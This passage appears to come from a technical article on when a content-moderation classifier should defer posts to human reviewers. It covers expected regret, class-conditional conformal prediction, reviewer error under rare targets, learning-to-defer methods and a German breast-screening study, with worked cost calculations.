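Reviewing a case may not remove all of its expected cost. Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, propose deferring cases based on their expected regret, which is the extra cost of acting on the model's limited knowledge instead of the true probabilities. An ambiguous case can have a high expected cost but no regret, because even a perfect model would face the same ambiguity.

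The two posts with an average threat probability of 3% show the difference. The expected cost of flagging a post is 5 times the probability that it is safe, so a version that gives a threat probability of 15% would flag the post at an expected cost of 4.25, while a version that gives 0% would dismiss it at an expected cost of 0.

| | All five versions give 3% | Four give 0%, one gives 15% |
|---|---|---|
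| Expected cost of dismissing, using the average | 3 | 3 |
| Average cost if each version is right and chooses its own action | 3 | 0.85 |
| Expected regret | 0 | 2.15 |

With a review price of 2, the expected-cost rule sends both posts to a reviewer, while the regret rule sends only the one on which the versions disagree. If reviewers can always find the true label, the expected-cost rule is right, because a review removes the whole expected cost of 3. If the post on which the versions agree is so ambiguous that a reviewer could do no better than estimate a 3% chance that it is a threat, the reviewer would dismiss it too and the review would be wasted.

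This reply supports a regret score based on the platform's own costs, but not necessarily C_k. Franc and Paplham show that mutual information is the expected regret under cross-entropy, a common training loss that ignores which errors are most harmful. Suppose half the versions give a post a 10% chance of being a threat and half give it 30%. C_k is 0.025, but every version would flag the post, because flagging has a lower expected cost than dismissing when the chance of a threat is above 4.8%. Finding out which versions were right would not change the action, so the regret under the platform's costs is zero.

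Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, connect the two goals. They prove that when a system must limit both its expected loss and its regret, the best score is

(1 − λ) × aleatoric uncertainty + λ × epistemic uncertainty,

with λ between ½ and 1. At ½ the score ranks cases by total uncertainty, and at 1 by regret alone. The formula uses the true values of both parts, which a real system can only estimate.

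Paplhám and colleagues tested 14 methods of estimating uncertainty on images that several people had labelled, using the share of people who chose each label as its true probability. On most collections, expected loss and regret ranked the images in similar orders, so methods that were good for one goal were usually good for the other. On two collections where the orders clearly differed, combining a method's two estimates reduced the typical distance from the best possible result by only 4% and 9%, compared with using the better estimate alone. These tests did not use higher costs for critical classes, but they suggest that the theoretical advantage of separating the two kinds of uncertainty is hard to obtain in practice.

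Disagreement can also reveal cases unlike the training data, where the average probability may be badly wrong. Hofman and colleagues found that mutual information was best at detecting such cases. Toure and Stephens trained a model to predict deaths among adults in intensive care and then gave it records of newborns. The sum of C_k over both outcomes ranked a newborn as more uncertain than an adult in 81.5% of random pairs, slightly more than the 80.2% for mutual information. C_k for death alone did so in only 74%, because much of the disagreement about newborns showed up in the score for survival. A system that scores only the critical class can therefore miss signs that a case is unfamiliar.

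## Class-conditional guarantees from conformal prediction

Rules based on expected cost or on disagreement between versions are only as reliable as the model's probabilities. Conformal prediction uses labelled past cases to measure how reliable the model's scores are, and sets its thresholds accordingly. For each case, it outputs a set of labels that contains the true label with a guaranteed frequency, even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong.

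### From scores to label sets

*Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure. Suppose the platform wants the prediction set to contain the true label for at least 90% of posts, so the allowed failure rate, α, is 10%. Ordinary posts and spam again count as one safe class.

1. Set aside labelled posts that the model did not see in training. These form the calibration set, here 990 safe posts and 10 threats.
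2. Give each post a nonconformity score, which measures how badly its true label fits the model's output. A common choice is one minus the probability of the true label, so a threat to which the model gave 3% scores 0.97.
3. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. With 1,000 posts, this is position 901. The score in that position, a quantile of the list, is the threshold.
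4. For a new post, compute the score that each label would have if it were the true one.
5. Put every label with a score at or below the threshold into the set.

The guarantee comes from an argument about ranks. If the new post comes from the same source as the calibration posts, the score of its true label is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 901 in 1,001 chance of falling at or below the threshold. The argument works for any model, provided the old and new posts are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely.

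Papers on conformal prediction use "coverage" for the share of cases whose prediction set contains the true label. "Inclusion rate" is a safer name for this, because the coverage of a system that defers is the share of cases it handles without deferring.

### A 90% inclusion rate with no threats included

The guarantee applies to the average over all posts. If the model gives threats very low probabilities, the 10 threats in the calibration set may have the 10 highest scores. The threshold, which is the 901st-lowest score, then comes from a safe post. The prediction sets include the true label for 901 of the 990 safe calibration posts (91.0%) and for none of the threats.

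For a class that makes up 1% of cases, the overall inclusion rate is

0.99 × rate for safe posts + 0.01 × rate for threats.

If the rate for threats is zero, a rate of 90.9% for safe posts is enough to bring the total to 90%. Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov (2026), in *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening*, rearrange this average to show how the larger class hides the failure:

shortfall of the rare class = (common share ÷ rare share) × surplus of the common class.

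If 1% of posts are threats, each percentage point of coverage above the target on safe posts can offset, in the overall average, a shortfall of 99 points on threats.

They measured the effect on four collections of molecules, with a target of 90%. The table also shows results with a separate threshold for each class.

| Data set | Share of the rarer class | Its inclusion rate, one threshold | Its inclusion rate, one per class | Average labels per set |
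|---|---|---|---|---|
| BACE (blocks an enzyme) | 46% | 89.4% | 89.3% | 1.23 → 1.23 |
| BBBP (enters the brain) | 23% | 64.8% | 90.3% | 1.05 → 1.26 |
| Tox21 (stress response) | 16% | 38.9% | 89.4% | 1.12 → 1.49 |
| ClinTox (toxic in clinical trials) | 8% | 4.2% | 94.6% | 0.99 → 1.75 |

The formula for the gap needs the common class's surplus as well as the class shares, and nobody knows that surplus until they have measured it. The class shares alone therefore don't predict the size of the gap, although Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov say they do. The formula shows how large a failure the average can hide, but a model that recognises the rare class easily may have no gap at all.

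Common classes can also have low inclusion rates if they are hard to recognise. On ImageNet, where the classes are roughly equal in size, Ding and colleagues found an overall rate of 89.8%, but the rate was 99.2% for flamingos and only 50.8% for water jugs.

### One threshold for each class

Class-conditional conformal prediction, also called Mondrian conformal prediction, runs the same procedure within each class. It sets the threshold for "threat" using only past threats and the threshold for "safe" using only past safe posts. The system acts on the label when a set contains exactly one, and sends every other case, including those with an empty set, to a reviewer.

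With two classes, this rule amounts to a review band. Let p be the probability of a threat, and let q_t and q_s be the two thresholds. The set contains "threat" when 1 − p is at most q_t, and "safe" when p is at most q_s. It contains both labels, and the system defers, when

1 − q_t ≤ p ≤ q_s.

If 1 − q_t is larger than q_s, posts between the two limits get an empty set and go to a reviewer as well.

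Suppose the platform has 99 past threats for calibration. At α = 10%, the threshold is the score in position 90, which belongs to the threat with the tenth-lowest probability. If that probability is 3% and q_s is 0.60, the system reviews posts whose probability of being a threat is between 3% and 60%. It defers post 2, which has an 8% chance of being a threat, and dismisses post 1, which has a 1% chance. The expected-cost rule gave almost the same band, 2% to 60%, but got its lower limit from the penalty for a missed threat instead of the scores of past threats.

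The platform should choose a different α for each class. With an α of 10% for both, the sets could leave out "safe" for 990 of the 9,900 safe posts, and the system might flag all of them as threats. An α of 0.1% for safe posts would limit false alarms to about 10.

The platform should also keep the safe classes merged. If they had separate labels, the set for post 1 could contain "ordinary" and "spam" but not "threat", and the rule would send the post to a reviewer.

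### A limit on dismissed threats

The system can dismiss a threat only if the prediction set contains a safe label but not "threat". The class-conditional threshold leaves "threat" out of the set for at most a fraction α of threats. The critical miss rate is therefore at most α, provided that reviewers recognise the threats they receive.

This holds even when the model is miscalibrated. The expected-cost rule missed 80 of 100 threats when a classifier put their probability at 1% instead of 8%. If the calibration threats follow the same pattern, the classifier also puts four-fifths of them at 1%. A lower limit above 1% would exclude far more than a tenth of the calibration threats, so the band has to start at 1% or below, and the system no longer dismisses posts with a probability of 1%.

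The guarantee does not limit the retained false negative rate. Policy A meets a 10% limit on the critical miss rate, but the system dismissed 67% of the threats it kept. If it had also deferred the five threats it flagged, that figure would be 100% and the guarantee would still hold.

The guarantee also doesn't limit the number of reviews. Suppose a useless classifier gives threats and safe posts random probabilities from the same distribution. At α = 10% for both classes, the lower limit falls at the 10th percentile of that distribution and the upper limit at the 90th. The system dismisses 10% of threats, as guaranteed, but sends 80% of all posts to reviewers.

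### The price in reviews

On ClinTox, the system raised the inclusion rate for toxic compounds from 4.2% to 94.6% by sending at least three-quarters of all compounds for review. Its prediction sets averaged 1.75 labels, and with only two classes, that means at least 75% of the sets contained both labels.

In *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, Singh and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 3,150 runs across 15 data sets, seven kinds of classifier, three calibration settings and ten random splits. The target inclusion rate was 90%. With a single threshold, the rate for the rarer class averaged 30.5%. It was lowest, at 0.8%, for faults in truck air-pressure systems, which made up 1.7% of that data set. Using a separate threshold for each class raised the average to 92.2% and the rate for truck faults to 89.8%.

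A prediction set that contains both labels always counts as a success on this measure, so part of the gain comes from deferring more cases. The share deferred rose from 12.5% to 38.3%. A version that Singh and colleagues call "cost-controlled" deferred 71.9%.

They set the cost of a missed case at 10 and of a false alarm at 1. The first three columns below come from their summary table, whose costs appear to exclude reviews. The last column adds 0.5 for each review.

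| Method | Inclusion rate, rarer class | Cases deferred | Cost per case, free reviews | Cost per case, reviews at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-based threshold, no review | 80.0% | 0% | 0.340 | 0.340 |
| One conformal threshold | 30.5% | 12.5% | 0.413 | 0.476 |
| One per class | 92.2% | 38.3% | 0.143 | 0.335 |
| One per class, cost-controlled | 97.7% | 71.9% | 0.021 | 0.381 |

On these figures, class-conditional deferral saves almost nothing over a cost-based threshold once a review costs 0.5. The paper's text reports a much better result at the same review cost, with costs of 0.313 for the cost-controlled version, 0.510 for the cost-based threshold and 0.682 for always using the more probable label. The cost-controlled version may defer fewer cases when reviews are more expensive, which could explain its 0.313. But the cost-based threshold never defers, so the review cost can't explain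 why its cost is 0.340 in the earlier figures and 0.510 in the text. The cost-controlled version saves 39% against the higher figure and 8% against the lower one.

The break-even price of a review has a similar problem. Singh and colleagues report that it rises from 0.82 to 4.35 as the cost of a missed case goes from 5 to 50. But the summary table implies about 0.51 for the plain class-conditional rule at a miss cost of 10, which is below that range. A price of 4.35 is also implausible whatever a miss costs, because flagging every deferred case would cost at most 1 per case in false alarms. A review could be worth 4.35 only when compared with a threshold that did much worse on those cases than flagging them all.

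Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov also report a large gain, but they count only decisions about the rarer class. On BBBP, with scores of +1 for a correct automatic decision, −5 for a wrong one and −0.5 for a laboratory test, separate thresholds raised the total score by 1,557 per 1,000 compounds in that class. The published rates imply that, for the common class, wrong automatic decisions rose from about 2% to 10% and the share sent to the laboratory from about 2% to 30%. Applying the same scores to both classes turns the gain into a loss of roughly 1,500. Separate thresholds could still be worthwhile if errors on the rarer class had a larger penalty, or if the common class had a smaller α.

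### How many past threats are enough

A class-conditional threshold exists only if the calibration set has enough cases of the class. The position (n + 1) × (1 − α) must be no higher than n, which requires

n ≥ 1 ÷ α − 1.

The minimum is 9 threats for α = 10% and 99 for α = 1%. With fewer, the threshold is infinite, so every set contains "threat". The guarantee still holds, but only because the label is always included, which means the system can't dismiss any post.

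The minimum gives a poor threshold, because the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the platform might have drawn. Ding and colleagues give the example of a class with 10 calibration cases and a target of 90%, where the true inclusion rate for that class has an 11% chance of being below 80%. With 99 threats, the 95% range for the true miss rate still runs from about 5% to 17%.

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter procedure, which ensures with a chosen confidence that the thresholds actually in use meet the target. If m past threats all happen to come from the easiest 90% of threats, even the highest score among them is too low a threshold. The probability of this is 0.9 to the power m. For two classes and 95% confidence overall, the paper's formula requires this probability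 to be at most 1.25%, so m must be at least 42. The table also shows how many random posts the platform would have to label, on average, to find enough threats if 1% of posts are threats.

| α for threats | Threats for a usable threshold | Posts to label | Threats for 95% confidence | Posts to label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 900 | 42 | 4,200 |
| 5% | 19 | 1,900 | 86 | 8,600 |
| 1% | 99 | 9,900 | 437 | 43,700 |

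Calibration examples must also be separate from training examples, so the few examples of a rare class must be split between the two. *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (2025) warns that thresholds for classes with few examples can be very noisy and often lead to oversized prediction sets.

### Borrowing cases from similar classes

Ding and colleagues propose clustered conformal prediction, which pools classes whose scores have similar distributions. The method uses part of the calibration set to compute several quantiles of each class's scores, groups classes with similar quantiles, and computes one threshold per group from the remaining cases. The table shows their results on iNaturalist photographs of 663 families of plants and animals, with a coverage target of 90%. Each cell gives the average distance from the target, in percentage points, and the average number of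 labels per set.

| Calibration cases per class, on average | One threshold | One per class | One per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.0; 3.1 labels | 8.7; 469 labels | 6.9; 3.1 labels |
| 20 | 7.0; 3.1 labels | 7.8; 364 labels | 6.4; 3.4 labels |
| 50 | 7.0; 3.2 labels | 5.8; 149 labels | 5.7; 3.7 labels |
| 75 | 7.0; 3.2 labels | 4.8; 55 labels | 5.3; 3.8 labels |

Clustering keeps the sets small and brings the classes somewhat closer to the 90% target. The distance from the target counts overshooting as well as falling short, so it makes separate thresholds look less safe than they are. With 10 cases per class, many classes have an infinite threshold, so their inclusion rate is 100%, which counts as 10 points off target.

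The guarantee is also weaker, because it applies to the average case in a cluster. If the score distributions of the classes in a cluster differ by at most ε, each class has an inclusion rate of at least 1 − α − ε. With α = 10% and ε = 5%, the platform could miss up to 15% of threats. If it pooled threats with a much more common kind of abuse, the more common class would largely determine the threshold. A class too rare to place in any cluster gets the single threshold for all classes, so the rarest classes get no extra protection.

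Ding and colleagues suggest a separate threshold for each class when even the rarest class has about 100 calibration cases, and clustering the classes when they average about 20 to 75 cases each. With fewer than about 10 cases per class, they see no alternative to a single threshold unless α is large.

Later work accepts weaker guarantees in return for usable sets. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, divide each class's probability by its base rate before computing one threshold. This is the same ratio that minimizes balanced error, and they prove that, with exact probabilities, it gives the best average inclusion rate across classes for a given set size. They tested it on photographs of 1,081 plant species:

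| Method | Average labels per set | Species with an inclusion rate of 50% or less |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 1.57 | 421 |
| One threshold, probabilities divided by base rates | 2.57 | 180 |
| One per class | 780 | 0 |

A weighted version multiplies the ratio by each class's importance, and it raised the inclusion rate for threatened species with only slightly larger sets. Both versions guarantee only the overall inclusion rate, so neither limits how often threatened species are left out.

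A class may have no calibration cases. *Predicted Class Correction* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) estimates the threshold for such a class from the classifier's weights, which show how close the class is to others the model might confuse it with. On 300 ImageNet classes with their calibration cases removed, this raised the lowest inclusion rate of any class by 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 11.0) without enlarging the sets. A simpler method that grouped classes by the same features gained 5.4 points, too small a difference to distinguish the two methods.

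But these classes were not rare in training. The gain disappeared when Octadion and colleagues distorted the weights by as much as weights differ for truly rare classes. With fewer than about 35 test cases per class, they could not detect an improvement in the worst class, even from a method that knew the correct labels. A platform with 20 labelled threats could therefore neither set a precise threshold nor check whether a new method had helped.

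### Changing base rates

Class-conditional thresholds don't use the base rates, so they stay valid if the base rates change but the cases within each class look the same as before. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) study this situation in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*. Suppose a single threshold includes 90.9% of safe posts and no threats. If a crisis raises the share of threats from 1% to 10%, the threshold's overall inclusion rate falls from 90% to 82%. Podkopaev and Ramdas restore the overall rate by weighting each calibration case by its class's new share divided by its old share, which requires an estimate of the new shares that class-conditional thresholds don't need.

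The limit applies to the rate of missed threats, not the number, so at α = 10% the system may dismiss 10 of 100 threats before the crisis and 100 of 1,000 during it. The review queue will also grow if the system defers a larger share of threats than of safe posts.

If the crisis also changes how people word their threats, the old thresholds may fail. Han and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about what has changed, the platform cannot find the right thresholds from unlabelled new posts, however many it collects. Two situations can produce the same stream of posts and differ only in which posts are threats, so the platform has to label new posts.

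### Who gets reviewed

Separate thresholds change which cases are reviewed as well as how many. On BBBP, most of the extra laboratory tests went to the common class. *The Coverage-Deferral Trade-Off* (Tasar, 2025) reports a related effect with separate thresholds for demographic groups, such as men and women, instead of classes. Across six data sets on subjects such as credit and reoffending, the average gap between groups in inclusion rates fell from 3.2 to 2.3 percentage points, but the average gap in deferral rates rose from 5.2 to 12.5 points.

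The increase in unequal deferral is clearer than the improvement in inclusion rates. Deferral became more unequal on all six data sets. The gap in inclusion rates widened on three, and its simple average across the six published results fell only from 2.4 to 2.2 points. Unequal deferral increased most on the German credit data, from 6 to 25 points, where a group had fewer than 100 calibration cases.

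Tasar notes that a review can protect people from a wrong automatic decision or burden them with delay, depending on the setting. Moving each group's threshold only part of the way from the shared value is a compromise between the two gaps, but it gives up the guarantee for each group.

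## Reviewers who err and review capacity that runs out

So far we have counted every deferred threat as caught, and policy A, which deferred 85 of the platform's 100 threats, did better than policy B, which deferred 15. But reviewers miss threats too. If they catch 70% of the threats they read, 35.5 threats are missed under policy A (10 by the system and 25.5 by reviewers) and 29.5 under policy B (25 by the system and 4.5 by reviewers).

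If r is the share of threats that reviewers catch, the two policies miss equally many when

10 + 85(1 − r) = 25 + 15(1 − r),

which gives r = 79%. If reviewers catch less than that, policy B is better. It depends less on its reviewers because the system flags 60 threats by itself, while under policy A it flags only five.

A 70% catch rate is not especially pessimistic. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) compared readings of 115,973 British mammograms with 39 months of follow-up. The first radiologist to read each mammogram caught 44% of the cancers, and an AI system caught 54%. Some of the cancers were probably not yet visible, so the catch rates for visible cancers would be higher.

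### Break-even accuracy by class

The expected-cost rule needs only a small change to allow for reviewer error. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, give the general form, which is to defer when the system's expected loss exceeds the reviewer's by at least the price of a review. Let m be the share of threats that reviewers dismiss and f the share of safe posts that they wrongly flag. For a post with threat probability p, a review then has an expected cost of

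C_h + C_fn × m × p + C_fp × f × (1 − p).

A review is worthwhile only if it costs less than both automatic actions:

- It beats dismissing the post if C_fn × (1 − m) × p > C_h + C_fp × f × (1 − p).
- It beats flagging the post if C_fp × (1 − f) × (1 − p) > C_h + C_fn × m × p.

The table applies these conditions to the platform's costs of 100 for a missed threat, 5 for a false alarm and 2 for a review.

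| Threats that reviewers catch | Safe posts they wrongly flag | Review band |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 2% to 60% |
| 95% | 0% | 2.1% to 30% |
| 90% | 0% | 2.2% to 20% |
| 70% | 0% | 2.9% to 8.6% |
| 70% | 10% | 3.5% to 7.2% |
| 40% | 0% | None |

The upper limit falls quickly because reviewers sometimes clear threats that the system would have flagged. Flagging a post with a 30% threat probability has an expected cost of 3.5, while sending it to reviewers who catch 70% of threats has an expected cost of 9 from missed threats alone.

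Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether reviewers are good enough. Of 1,000 posts like post 2, 80 are threats. Reviewers who catch 70% of threats and wrongly flag 10% of safe posts would judge 88.4% of these posts correctly but miss 24 threats.

| | Dismiss all | Flag all | Review all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats missed | 80 | 0 | 24 |
| False alarms | 0 | 920 | 92 |
| Accuracy | 92% | 8% | 88% |
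| Total cost, with reviews | 8,000 | 4,600 | 4,860 |

The most accurate option has the highest cost, and the least accurate has the lowest. Reviewers need to catch more than 31% of the threats to improve on a system that would dismiss these posts, and more than 73% to improve on one that would flag them. Reviewers who catch 70% can still improve on automatic flagging, but only if they wrongly flag fewer than about 4% of safe posts.

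### People miss more targets when targets are rare

A reviewer's catch rate can fall when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) notes that later studies also found it in airport screeners and drivers.

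Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months, keeping the share with cancer at about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the 50 cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. They knew the laboratory session was a study, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. Still, all six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

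The low-prevalence effect seems to come mainly from caution. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before they reported one, but they were not reliably worse at telling targets from other items. Professionals were not significantly less affected than novices. Smaller studies reported larger effects, so the average may be exaggerated. The shift toward caution was larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right, which rarely happens in real review work.

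*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation, based on an experiment with 60 people. But lapses of attention should also make people worse at telling targets apart, and Caruso and colleagues found no reliable sign of that.

### What deferral does to the review queue

The deferral policy determines how common threats are in the review queue. They make up 8.5% of the posts that policy A defers and 1.5% of those that policy B defers. Policy A's reviewers would probably catch a larger share of the threats they see, so assuming the same catch rate for both policies probably biased the comparison against policy A. If policy B's reviewers caught only half of their threats, policy A would need a catch rate of 74% to do better, instead of 79%. The difference is small because policy B sends so few threats to reviewers.

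The frequency of each kind of threat may matter too. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study of a game in which players looked for illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Reviewers who often see one kind of threat may still be unprepared for another.

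One remedy is to show reviewers more targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried. The only one that raised detection added short bursts in which targets were common and told people how they had done. False alarms also increased.

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tried something similar on a commercial platform where people label medical images. A fifth of the unlabelled images showed cancerous blood cells. Mixed in with them were images with known answers, on which the labellers received feedback. When half of these known images showed cancerous cells, instead of a fifth, labellers missed fewer of the cancerous cells in the unlabelled images. On our platform, raising threats to 10% of policy B's queue would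 mean filling about 86 of the 1,000 review places with past threats whose labels are known.

Adding reviewers doesn't always help. Epping and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which students missed 51% of cancerous cells when 10% of the images showed them. Majority votes among seven students missed even more, because voting tends to amplify errors that most voters make. A safer rule for rare threats is to flag a post if either of two reviewers flags it. Two reviewers who each catch 70% of threats, and whose errors are independent, would together catch 91%. But they would also flag more safe posts, and each post would need two reviews.

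### Telling reviewers that the model deferred

Reviewers may also do better if they know why a case was sent to them. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022) asked 198 people whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti showed an animal. They chose 80 photographs that the model had deferred, exactly half of which it had predicted correctly. Each person saw 20 of them under each of four conditions.

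| What people were shown with the photograph | Their accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.4% |
| That the model had deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | about 56% |
| Both | about 59% |

The last two figures follow from the averages that Bondi and colleagues report. The researchers suggest that people concentrated harder when they knew a photograph was difficult, but the study did not measure effort.

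Seeing the model's prediction made people less accurate because wrong predictions misled them more than correct ones helped. Compared with no message, showing only the prediction lowered accuracy by 8.7 percentage points on photographs the model got wrong and raised it by 5.1 points on those it got right. Even without seeing the prediction, people tended to agree with the model where it was right, so there were fewer wrong answers for a correct prediction to fix.

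People and the model also found the same photographs hard. Without seeing the model's prediction, people were right on 66% of the photographs that the model got right, but only 51% of those it got wrong, which is no better than guessing. On a broader sample of photographs, individual volunteers were right 96% of the time. These were different groups of people, but the gap is so large that a platform should measure its reviewers' accuracy on deferred cases instead of relying on their usual accuracy.

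Bondi and colleagues doubt that the messages would have the same effects in other tasks. Their photographs were also balanced between those with and without animals, so the experiment does not show how the messages affect people looking for rare targets.

### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold sends reviewers the cases where the model has low confidence, even if the reviewers are no more likely to be right. Learning to defer also estimates how likely a reviewer is to be right about each case, usually by training on reviewers' past decisions. It defers a case when the reviewer is likely to do sufficiently better than the model.

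Some methods train the classifier and the deferral rule together, so that the classifier can concentrate on the cases it will keep. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, warn that such a classifier would do badly if reviewers were unavailable and it had to decide the other cases as well. Their own method, DeCCaF, trains the parts separately:

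1. A classifier estimates the probability that a case is fraud.
2. A second model estimates the probability that a particular reviewer will decide the case correctly. It learns from past decisions and needs only one reviewer's decision on each case.
3. A solver assigns a whole batch of cases, such as one day's, to the reviewers and the classifier. It looks for the assignment with the highest total probability of correct decisions that respects each reviewer's workload limit.

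Assigning a whole batch of cases together can make better use of a limited team than assigning them one at a time. Suppose Ana and Ben can each take one more case. Ana has a 90% chance of being right about either case, while Ben has an 85% chance on the first and a 50% chance on the second. A system that gives each case in turn to the best available reviewer would send the first to Ana and the second to Ben, for 1.40 expected correct decisions. Giving the first to Ben and the second to Ana raises this to 1.75. However, cases have to wait for the batch, which could be dangerous if one involves an urgent threat.

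### The fraud experiments

Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on artificial bank account applications, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. A first model raised alerts, and a team of nine simulated analysts and one classifier decided each one. The table shows the average cost per 100 alerts, where a missed fraud costs 1. "Separate models" is an earlier method that trains one model for each analyst and moves to the next-best analyst when the first choice has reached capacity.

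| Alerts | False alarms that cost as much as one missed fraud | Classifier alone | Random assignment | Separate models | DeCCaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer | 88 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Fewer | 18 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| Fewer | 3.5 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| More | 88 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| More | 18 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| More | 3.5 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

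DeCCaF was significantly better than both random assignment and separate models in five of the six scenarios, and the result in the first scenario was inconclusive. Alves and colleagues report an average saving of 8.4%, which is roughly DeCCaF's lead over separate models.

The experiment tests how to assign cases more than how many to defer, because each analyst and the classifier had to take about a tenth of the alerts. The analysts' errors came from a formula based on case details and the first model's score, and the analysts didn't get tired or become more cautious when fraud was rare. When a missed fraud cost as much as 88 false alarms, the model of the analysts was worse than chance at predicting when they would be right.

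DeCCaF also handles costs imperfectly when cases compete for reviewers. It gives costly errors more weight in training, which leads to the right choice for a single case, but the solver then adds up these probabilities as if every case had equal stakes. As with Chow's rule after balanced training, two posts can look equally doubtful even though deciding one automatically has a much higher expected cost. Minimizing total expected cost directly would avoid this.

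The budget rule from Yu and colleagues can be extended in the same way, by subtracting the expected cost of reviewer errors from the saving on each review. When capacity runs out, the system should still choose the action with the lowest expected cost for each post that no reviewer will read.

Alves and colleagues point out that assigning cases by skill can make the best reviewers look worse in performance evaluations, because they may get the hardest cases. They suggest giving everyone some randomly chosen cases, which would also provide fresh data on how reviewers' accuracy changes.

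*FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and Leitão, 2023) describes a larger test collection built by the same group, with 50 simulated analysts and 300 test scenarios. *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, a later paper by Pearson, Alves and colleagues, addresses changing data, which can make estimates of both the classifier's and the analysts' accuracy unreliable. Their system uses epistemic uncertainty to choose between deferral policies, and it outperformed earlier methods on fraud detection.

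### Rare classes and rarely used experts

An expert may rarely be needed even if no class is rare. Suppose only one of the platform's reviewers reads Basque. She is the best choice for a small share of posts, most of them harmless, so a deferral system may overlook her. Cortes and colleagues address this imbalance between experts in their 2026 work on deferral.

The MILD method treats the choice of expert as a classification problem, with the experts as the classes. It gives each expert a separate margin, which sets how clearly the system must prefer that expert during training. The tests covered four image collections and the task of sending exam questions to language models of different sizes. On the exam questions, MILD made more use of small, cheap models.

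MILD penalizes a missed threat no more than any other error. The usual version of the problem assigns a penalty of 1 to every wrong answer, plus a fee for using the expert. A platform with both rare threats and rarely used specialists would also have to include a penalty specific to missed threats. The experts in these tests were all existing models, with no limit on how many cases each could take.

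### Breast screening in Germany

PRAIM studied AI-supported breast screening in routine use, covering 461,818 women at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023 (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently, and if either found something suspicious, a group discussed whether to recall her for more tests.

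The AI system tagged examinations as "normal" when it was confident they were clear, which was 57% of them. It also had a "safety net" for the 1.5% it rated most suspicious. If a radiologist judged one of these to be clear, an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. The alert appeared only after the radiologist's first judgment, so it couldn't influence that judgment, unlike the predictions in Bondi and colleagues' experiment.

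The radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each examination, and many preferred to use it for those tagged normal. Eisemann and colleagues therefore reweighted the results to make the examinations read with the AI comparable to those read without it.

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |
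| Cancers detected, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Women recalled, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |

After adjustment, detection was 17.6% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), and the recall rate was about the same. The recall result depends heavily on the adjustment, since the unadjusted rate was higher with AI. More than half of the extra cancers were of an early, non-invasive type, some of which might never have caused harm.

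The safety net shows how a second check can catch a reviewer's misses. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or 12% of all cancers found in the AI group. The alerts therefore directed radiologists' attention to a small set of examinations, at least 9% of which showed cancer, compared with 0.6% of all examinations in that group.

Radiologists in PRAIM still read the examinations tagged normal, so no examinations were automated. In the AI group, they recalled 1,905 women whose examinations had been tagged normal and found 20 cancers among them. Eisemann and colleagues estimated that if nobody had read these examinations, detection would still have been 16.7% higher and recalls 15% lower than without AI.

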